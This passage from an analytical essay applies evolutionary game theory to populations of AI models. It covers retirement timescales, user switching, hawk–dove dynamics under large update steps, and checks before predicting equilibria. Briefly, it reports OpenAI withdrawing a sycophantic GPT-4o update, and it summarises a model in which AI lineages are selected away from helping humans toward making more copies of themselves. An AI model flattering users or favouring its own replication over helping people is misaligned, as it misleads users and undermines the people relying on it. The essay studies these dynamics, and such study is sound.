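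Users who leave a model sometimes return. In several groups of DeepSeek users, activity fell and then rose again around the second or third month, which Aubakirova and colleagues call highly unusual. Many people also use several models at once, so they can shift work between them without abandoning any. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 170 active users of AI chat assistants, 82% used at least two.

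OpenRouter is a small and unusual sample. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that it carries about 2% of the world's token use and probably over-represents developers and other sophisticated users. Its main attraction is easy access to many models, so its users probably switch models more readily than companies that have built their software around one.

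### Retirement and old models that remain in use

Anthropic retires models much more slowly than it releases them. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly a year, Sonnet 4.5 for 14 months and Haiku 3 for about 25 months. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and its most recent notices have been close to that minimum.

Because developers release models faster than they retire them, several generations are in use at the same time. In early December 2026, Anthropic's schedule listed 16 active models and two that still worked but were marked for retirement. Six of the 18 were versions of Opus. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they operate, so a model can disappear from one service and remain on another.

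Older language models have stayed in use longer in scientific research than newer ones. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models through about 108,000 papers that cited them, counting a model as adopted only if researchers had used it to produce a result. Adoption typically rose, peaked and then fell. It peaked after 4.0 years for models released in 2019 and after 1.5 years for those released in 2023.

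Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its yearly adoption stays above half its peak. Lifespans shortened by 23% with each later year of release, a rate that would halve them about every two years and eight months. Researchers have had less time to observe newer models, which could explain some of the decline, but it persisted when Trišović varied the minimum age for including a model. Papers also appear some time after the work they report, so these figures probably lag behind researchers' current choices.

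A third sample covers people who run models on their own or rented computers. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. They found 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last. On an average day, about 6% of the servers' internet addresses were replaced, although the total changed little that day.

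The median address appeared on 5 days, the median model on 18, and the median version of the Ollama software on 114. Some models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, were present almost every day. The most common software version over the year dated from 2024 and had a known security flaw.

This survey leaves out servers behind firewalls and probably over-represents careless operators. It also counts addresses, so a server that changed its address would look like one server leaving and another arriving.

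The table places these times side by side. Processes with entries in the same column can overlap.

| Process | Hours or less | Days | Weeks | Months | A year or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change within a session | Drift within 8 rounds | | | | |
| Memory across sessions | As soon as the next session | | | | |
| Retraining on live use | 1.5 to 5 hours per cycle | | | | |
| Withdrawal of a faulty update | | About 4 days | | | |
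| New releases | | | 6 to 10 weeks between Opus versions | | |
| Users switching | | | A few weeks for a new model's use to stabilise | 40% of some early groups remain after 5 months | |
| Exposed servers disappearing | | Median address seen on 5 days | | | |
| Retirement | | | At least 60 days' notice | | 12 to 25 months after release |
| Decline in scientific use | | | | | Begins after 1.5 to 4 years |

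The timescales of model releases and user switching overlap most clearly. Use of a new model may have only just stabilised when the next one arrives, and many users of older models have not yet switched.

Live retraining is much faster than any of the population changes. If use of a new model takes three weeks to stabilise, Cursor could retrain Composer about 100 times in that period on its five-hour cycle. By contrast, traits changed more slowly than population size in most of the biological cases that DeLong and colleagues collected. The comparison is inexact because nobody has measured how much Composer's behaviour changes per cycle relative to the change in its number of users.

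### When turnover is selection

A population can replace its members quickly without evolving. Turnover counts as selection only if heritable differences between models affect which ones people keep or copy.

In two months, the share of Ollama servers running software with one particular security flaw fell from 61% to 41%. Most of the improvement came from old servers disappearing and new ones arriving with newer software, which is easy to mistake for operators upgrading. Across five such flaws, at most 2.9% of the affected addresses upgraded during the study.

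In terms of the Price equation for lineages, nearly all of the change came from servers being replaced and very little from change within each server. But this replacement was not necessarily selection. New servers often have recent software because that is what their operators downloaded, which is closer to immigration than to natural selection, unless having the flaw also made a server more likely to disappear.

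Retirement by age has a similar effect. If a company withdrew every model a year after release, retirement would not favour any trait among models released at the same time. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, which is fairly close to retirement by age.

Claude Opus 3 is an exception, because its traits did affect its survival. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, partly because many people loved its distinctive character. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

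A better test compares models released at the same time. After accounting for release year, Trišović found that a model's size, design and openness explained very little about how long researchers used it. They explained somewhat more about how many researchers used it, and larger models attracted more. Selection among these models may therefore work more through how widely people adopt them than through how long they last. But the study covered only 62 models, so it could have missed moderate effects on lifespan.

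Selection produces evolution only if later models inherit the favoured trait. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found that fine-tuned models often keep their parent's licence, language and task. These traits are recorded as labels, so the finding is weaker evidence that behaviour such as sycophancy is inherited. Keeping Opus 3 online would not by itself make later models resemble it. For that, Anthropic would have to reuse its weights or outputs, or aim for the same character in training.

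### Copies and stored weights

AI models also multiply differently from organisms. The operator starts more copies when requests increase, if there is enough computing power, and can shut them down when requests fall. A model can therefore spread because its price drops or because a company makes it the default, even if the model itself doesn't change.

The operator can also move users directly. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, and the company recommends a replacement, which may gain many users at once without competing for them. Anthropic says that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, so its models compete for computing power even if they have different users.

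A model's use can also grow because the whole market is growing. *Demand for LLMs* notes that Gemini 2.5's continued rise was consistent with OpenRouter's overall growth. If every model's use doubles, their shares stay the same and there has been no selection among them.

A retired model can be brought back as long as someone keeps its weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o for all its users in about a day. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it after the developer stops offering it.

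Stored weights resemble the resting eggs of water fleas, but a few hatched water fleas need many generations to become common again. An operator with enough computing power can give a restored model millions of users immediately.

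## When equilibrium predictions hold for fast-changing AI populations

Finding an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) requires only the payoffs, so an analyst can predict where a population of AI agents will end up without knowing how often developers retrain or how quickly users switch. But a prediction that the population will be at the ESS next year depends on four separate questions:

- Can a rare alternative spread once the strategy is common?
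- Does the population reach the strategy from its current mix?
- How long does that take?
- Do the payoffs stay the same in the meantime?

An ESS is only guaranteed to resist alternatives that are rare, but a new AI model can have millions of users from its first day. Suppose that two agents each get a payoff of 2 if both use protocol A, 1 if both use protocol B and 0 if they use different ones. Universal use of B is an ESS, because a rare user of A almost never meets another. But A does better once more than a third of agents use it, so a release that moves 40% of them to A at once can displace B.

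### Hawk–dove with small and large steps

The hawk–dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, shows how a population can fail to reach an ESS. Two individuals compete for a prize worth 2. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves get half each on average. Two hawks fight, and the loser's payoff is −4, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
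|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

If x is the share of hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3x on average and a dove earns 1 − x. The hawk's advantage is therefore 1 − 2x, which is positive when hawks are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority, so the ESS is half hawks.

When residents play hawk exactly half the time, every strategy earns 0.5, so a rare mutant does as well as the residents and the strict inequality given earlier does not hold. Maynard Smith's fuller definition also counts a strategy as an ESS if mutants earn less than residents as they spread. For example, once mutants that always play hawk make up 10% of the population, residents earn 0.05 more than the mutants.

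The replicator equation assumes continuous change, and under it any mix of hawks and doves moves smoothly towards half hawks and half doves. Suppose instead that the population changes in steps, and that each update adds β(1 − 2x) to the log-odds of hawk, ln[x/(1 − x)], where x is the fraction of hawks. The step size β sets how strongly each update responds to the difference in payoffs. Computer scientists call this rule multiplicative or exponential weights.

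Write L for the log-odds, which are zero at the ESS. Close to it, x is about ½ + L/4, so the hawk's advantage is about −L/2 and

L after the update ≈ L − βL/2 = (1 − β/2)L

Each update therefore multiplies a small deviation by 1 − β/2. The deviation shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so the ESS is stable when β is below 4. When β is between 2 and 4, the population overshoots the ESS at every update, but by less each time, while above 4, small overshoots grow.

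| Share of hawks | β = 1 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| After one update | 55% | 31% |
| After two | 53% | 81% |
| After three | 51% | 9% |

With β at 6, the population ends up alternating between about 7% and 93% hawks. The payoffs and the ESS are the same in both columns.

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, prove that above the threshold, a cycle of this kind attracts almost every starting mix. They also prove that large enough steps produce chaos if the two strategies gain different amounts from being rare. Cycling can begin at much smaller step sizes than chaos. In their example with an equilibrium at 45%, they detect a cycle of period three, which is a sign of chaos, at about seven times the step size at which the equilibrium becomes unstable.

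The threshold for β also depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for losing a fight rises from 4 to 8, the ESS falls to a quarter hawks and the threshold falls from 4 to about 2.7. A population with β at 3 would settle under the old penalty but cycle under the new one.

The update rule also matters. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three rules that all become the replicator equation when steps are small. Under the biological rule, each type grows by a factor of 1 + (step size × payoff), and the population converges however large the step. In their version of the game, hawks earn 1 − x and doves earn x, where x is the share of hawks, which leaves the difference between the two payoffs unchanged. With a step of 6, a population at 60% hawks goes to 53%. A very large step multiplies the ratio of hawks to doves by almost (1 − x)/x, which brings any mix close to half hawks without overshooting.

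When agents copy a better-performing agent they meet, large steps can cause chaos if a strategy's equilibrium share is between about 44% and 56%. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) also discusses chaos under this kind of imitation in a wide range of games. The replicator equation alone therefore does not justify an equilibrium prediction unless the real updates are small.

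### What a large step means for a release

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that resembles the hawk–dove game. Many AI assistants share an online service that slows down when it receives too many requests, and each can use it aggressively or hold back.

Suppose a company reviews its assistants every eight weeks and finds that the aggressive ones, 60% of the total, earned 0.2 less than the others. If the strength of its response, β, is 1, the company multiplies the odds of restraint by about 1.2. If β is 6, it multiplies them by 3.3, and only 31% of assistants remain aggressive. Aggression now has the advantage, but the company will not learn this until the next review. When β is large, many agents therefore change together in response to a measurement, and their change makes that measurement out of date.

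A gradual rollout helps only if the company measures the payoffs again between stages. Six updates with β at 1, each using new measurements, take the aggressive share from 60% to 50.2%. If the company divides the original change into six parts but bases all of them on the first measurement, the share still falls to 31%.

The effective step can also grow without anyone changing the agents. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study users who choose between two routes that get slower with traffic. More traffic increases the difference in delay between the routes, so the same learning rate causes a bigger shift. If each route's delay is half its load and the learning rate is 1%, the even split becomes unstable at a total load of about 800. Traffic that was stable in a small trial of a service could therefore begin to cycle as more people use it.

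Very small steps avoid overshooting but can take too long. With β at 0.01, a deviation from the hawk–dove ESS shrinks by 0.5% per update and needs about 460 updates to shrink tenfold. That takes 96 days on the five-hour cycle that Cursor has reached with Composer, but about 70 years if each update is a new model released every eight weeks. If the payoffs changed after 100 updates, the population would have moved only about 40% of the way to the old equilibrium.

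### Games in which learning does not settle

Smaller steps are enough to stabilise hawk–dove, but not every game. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated pairs of players who each had 50 possible moves and random payoffs. The players gradually favoured moves that had earned high payoffs. Their strategies tended to settle when one player's gain was close to the other's loss and both forgot old results quickly. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and both had long memories, the strategies typically cycled or became chaotic.

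Galla and Farmer assumed that players changed their strategies slowly compared with how often they played, so each update reflected average payoffs rather than the luck of one round. This separation did not prevent chaos, because each player was still learning while the other changed. They found that, for very small steps, stability depends on how fast players forget relative to how strongly they respond to payoffs, so reducing both by the same proportion does not make the learning more stable.

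In the chaotic games, a move's probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² before the move became common again. No real population could keep a strategy that rare. Some simulations followed complicated paths for a long time before suddenly settling, so an analyst who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that they would never settle.

A more general result concerns Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not ESSs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that, in some games, no continuous rule that determines players' next strategies entirely from their current ones can lead from every starting point to the Nash equilibria.

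The paper's main example is a variant of rock–paper–scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all possible strategies has no hole, so it cannot flow smoothly onto a loop unless some points fail to converge to it. The paper also shows that for some similar games, no such rule converges even to approximate equilibria, where a player could gain at most about 0.09 by switching strategies, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

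*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that the proof for exact equilibria relies on an unusual game and a demanding definition of convergence. In more typical games, one rule that works is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But the players would have to find that equilibrium before taking their first step, and computer scientists believe no efficient method can do this for every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges has a similar problem.

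These theorems are a weaker objection to predicting an ESS than to predicting Nash equilibria in general, because under the continuous replicator equation a population that starts close enough to an ESS will approach it. The objection is stronger when a prediction assumes that agents will find some equilibrium in a game that may have no ESS.

Large populations may also be easier to predict than pairs of players. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that in nearly every typical game with many more players than strategies per player, a simple rule eventually reaches an equilibrium without randomised strategies, if one exists. The result leaves open how long this takes, which could matter more than convergence itself when models are in use for only a year or two.

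### Averages, regret and different learning speeds

One defence of equilibrium analysis is that averages can match the equilibrium even when the population does not settle. In the hawk–dove cycle, the log-odds return to their starting value, so the average of 1 − 2x over the cycle is zero and the average share of hawks is exactly half. Chotibut and colleagues prove a similar result for their two routes, even when traffic is chaotic.

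The average payoff can differ greatly from its equilibrium value. In hawk–dove, the average payoff is 1 − 2x², which gives 0.5 at the ESS. In the cycle with β at 6, it is 0.99 when 7% of the population are hawks and −0.73 when 93% are, which averages to 0.13 over the cycle. An analyst relying on the equilibrium would correctly predict the average share of hawks but greatly overestimate how well the agents do. In the routing model, the average cost can approach twice the optimum, the worst possible result, even though the equilibrium is optimal.

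Another defence relies on regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best single strategy would have earned over the same period. A no-regret algorithm shrinks a player's average regret towards zero. If all players use such algorithms, the frequencies with which they play each combination of strategies converge to a broad set called the coarse correlated equilibria.

This guarantee requires suitable step sizes. In the hawk–dove cycle, an agent would have averaged 0.5 per round by always playing dove or always playing hawk. The average agent earns about 0.37 less than that per round, and this regret does not shrink. Players can reduce their step sizes over time, but Chotibut and colleagues show that the benefit may take arbitrarily long to arrive. If the number of users grows fast enough in the meantime, the instability can last indefinitely.

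As Falniowski and Mertikopoulos explain, the guarantee also does not describe what players do from day to day. In some games, players can satisfy it while using only strategies that are always worse than another available strategy.

A more practical response is to design learning algorithms that converge. In the extra-gradient method, each player calculates a trial step, then uses the payoffs there to choose the real step. Milionis and colleagues list this among several methods that provably converge in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

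Designers can also separate the timescales deliberately. In 2003, David Leslie and Edmund Collins let players learn at very different rates. The fast learner can nearly settle on its best response before the slow learner has changed much, so the slow learner faces a predictable opponent. Leslie and Collins proved that such players converge in some games where players with equal learning rates do not, including a variant of rock–paper–scissors.

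A company could use this approach for agents it controls, for example by updating one group daily and another every few months. It is harder to use across a market, because no one controls how fast rival developers and their users learn.

### Speed assumptions in studies of AI populations

Willis and colleagues asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games about shared resources or shared risks. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies that put the group first and 512 that put the agent's own interests first, then turned them into code.

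They then simulated 512 users, each with a preferred model and attitude. In every generation, users played in groups of 4 or 64. Each user compared their payoff with one random user's and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and the table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

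| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Using a common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups probably do better because some, by chance, consist entirely of group-minded agents, and other users copy their success. Willis and colleagues say they describe where imitation leads, not how long it would take in any real deployment.

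Under their copying rule, a user whose payoff is 0.1 lower than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, copies that user with a probability of 52.5%, and a user whose payoff is 0.1 higher does so with a probability of 47.5%. By a rough calculation, an attitude that keeps a 0.1 advantage takes about 88 generations to spread from 10% of users to 90%. That is three months if users compare results daily, but more than 13 years if they do so only when a new model appears, every eight weeks.

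The same three models and their strategies remain available throughout the simulation, but real developers would probably have retired all three long before 2,000 eight-week generations, or about 300 years, had passed. The prediction of poor outcomes is therefore more relevant where users copy one another quickly. The rule also changes the share of users with a given attitude by at most about 12 percentage points per generation on average, apart from random changes, so it does not represent a company that changes the default for everyone at once.

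A final average can also hide continuing cycles, as the counts of phage and bacteria did. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* followed 50 GPT-4o agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma while their prompts evolved for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, but it went through "extreme oscillations" when the agents were all connected to each other or connected only through one central agent.

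Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, states the conditions for applying evolutionary theory to AI lineages unusually clearly. The paper asks when selection favours models that distinguish between the states of the world that matter for their tasks. Its result about populations requires that:

- each lineage makes the same distinctions throughout the period;
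- a model's success depends on its own performance and not on how common other models are;
- people choose the parents of new models in proportion to that success;
- new models inherit the distinctions their parents make, apart from random changes;
- the tasks stay roughly the same.

The theory requires a lineage's distinctions to stay fixed, which they do while its weights are frozen. New prompts do not change them, because prompts can only draw on distinctions the weights already allow. Retraining can change them, so the theory may apply to an ordinary model for months but to Composer for only a few hours.

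The hawk–dove game fails a different condition even if every agent is frozen, because how well each strategy does depends on how many agents already use it. The replicator equation allows for this dependence, but Dalla Riva's result does not. Dalla Riva expects mild dependence to do little harm, and considers some other departures, such as distilling one model into another, harmless because they only speed up the search for the same target. Changes in tasks or developers' goals are more serious because they change the target. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible for small laboratory models than for commercial markets.

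In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model two populations that change at different speeds. AI instances either spend some of their resources helping humans or use everything to make more copies. Occasional failures affect all the instances in a lineage at once, and humans are more likely to restore the helpful ones. Helping therefore slows copying in normal times but improves the chance of recovery after a failure.

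Let p be the chance of such a failure in each AI generation and c the share of resources that helping uses. If restoration is the only reward, selection favours helping in at most p/c of cases. If p is 2% and c is 10%, the limit is 20%.

Lo and Zhao note that this limit depends on what counts as a generation. Suppose the figures above describe three-month generations. The chance of at least one failure over a year is then 7.8%. Redefining a generation as a year raises the limit to 78% if helping still takes 10% of resources per generation. If that share compounds as the risk does, it becomes 34% and the limit is 23%. An analyst would need evidence about how failures and the resources used for helping accumulate in real systems before using the limit as a prediction.

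The model assumes 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation, based on AI cycles of three months to a year. Many of its results assume that AI behaviour reaches its best value within each human generation. Lo and Zhao's own simulations suggest that this can take much longer. With 50 AI generations per human generation, populations in three examples typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to get close to that value.

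Those examples begin when humans stop restricting which AI systems can spread. During the first human generation afterwards, at least 87% of AI actions are still helpful on average, but the long-run shares are 48%, 38% and 20%. The lowest is below the one third that humans need to survive in that example. An observer could see decades of mostly helpful behaviour while selection slowly moved the population towards a dangerous equilibrium.

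Humans may respond too slowly in Lo and Zhao's model. The tendency to reward helpful AI is modeled as a trait that spreads through human reproduction, but people can change how they treat an AI system much faster than that. For example, OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it.

### Checks before relying on an ESS

An analyst can estimate the step size, β, from ordinary records. Suppose hawks earn 0.2 less than doves and one update reduces their share from 60% to 45%. The log-odds fall by 0.61, and dividing this by the payoff difference of 0.2 gives a β of about 3. With that step size, the population in the original hawk–dove game would overshoot but still settle. One update gives only a rough estimate, and outside events may have caused part of the change, so the analyst should compare several updates.

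A good first check is to convert the number of updates a prediction requires into calendar time, because this needs no new experiment and can rule out the prediction immediately. The table lists this and other checks, each with a failure it could have caught. Deployed systems provide evidence about speed and changing rewards, but the evidence about whether populations reach an equilibrium comes from theory, simulations and living organisms.

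| Check | Failure it could catch | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the number of updates into calendar time and compare it with how long models stay in use | Lo and Zhao's AI populations needed at least 600 generations to get close to equilibrium | Simulation; retirement dates of deployed models |
| Test alternatives at the share a real release would give them | Protocol B resists a few users of A but not 40% | Theory |
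| Disturb the mix and apply the real update rule and step size | Hawk–dove cycles when β is 6; algae and rotifers cycled when the algae could evolve | Theory; laboratory cultures |
| Measure payoffs again as the population changes | Guppies depleted their own food; Cursor had to correct Composer's rewards twice | Field experiment; deployed system |
| Follow each type over time, along with average payoffs | Phage kept cycling while total bacteria stayed level; hawks averaged half while payoffs fell | Laboratory cultures; theory |
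| Check whether models' weights change during the period | Dalla Riva's population result no longer applies if retraining changes the distinctions a model makes; Composer can change every five hours | Theory; deployed system |
| Repeat the calculation with a different generation length | The limit on helpful behaviour can rise from 20% to 78% | Theory |
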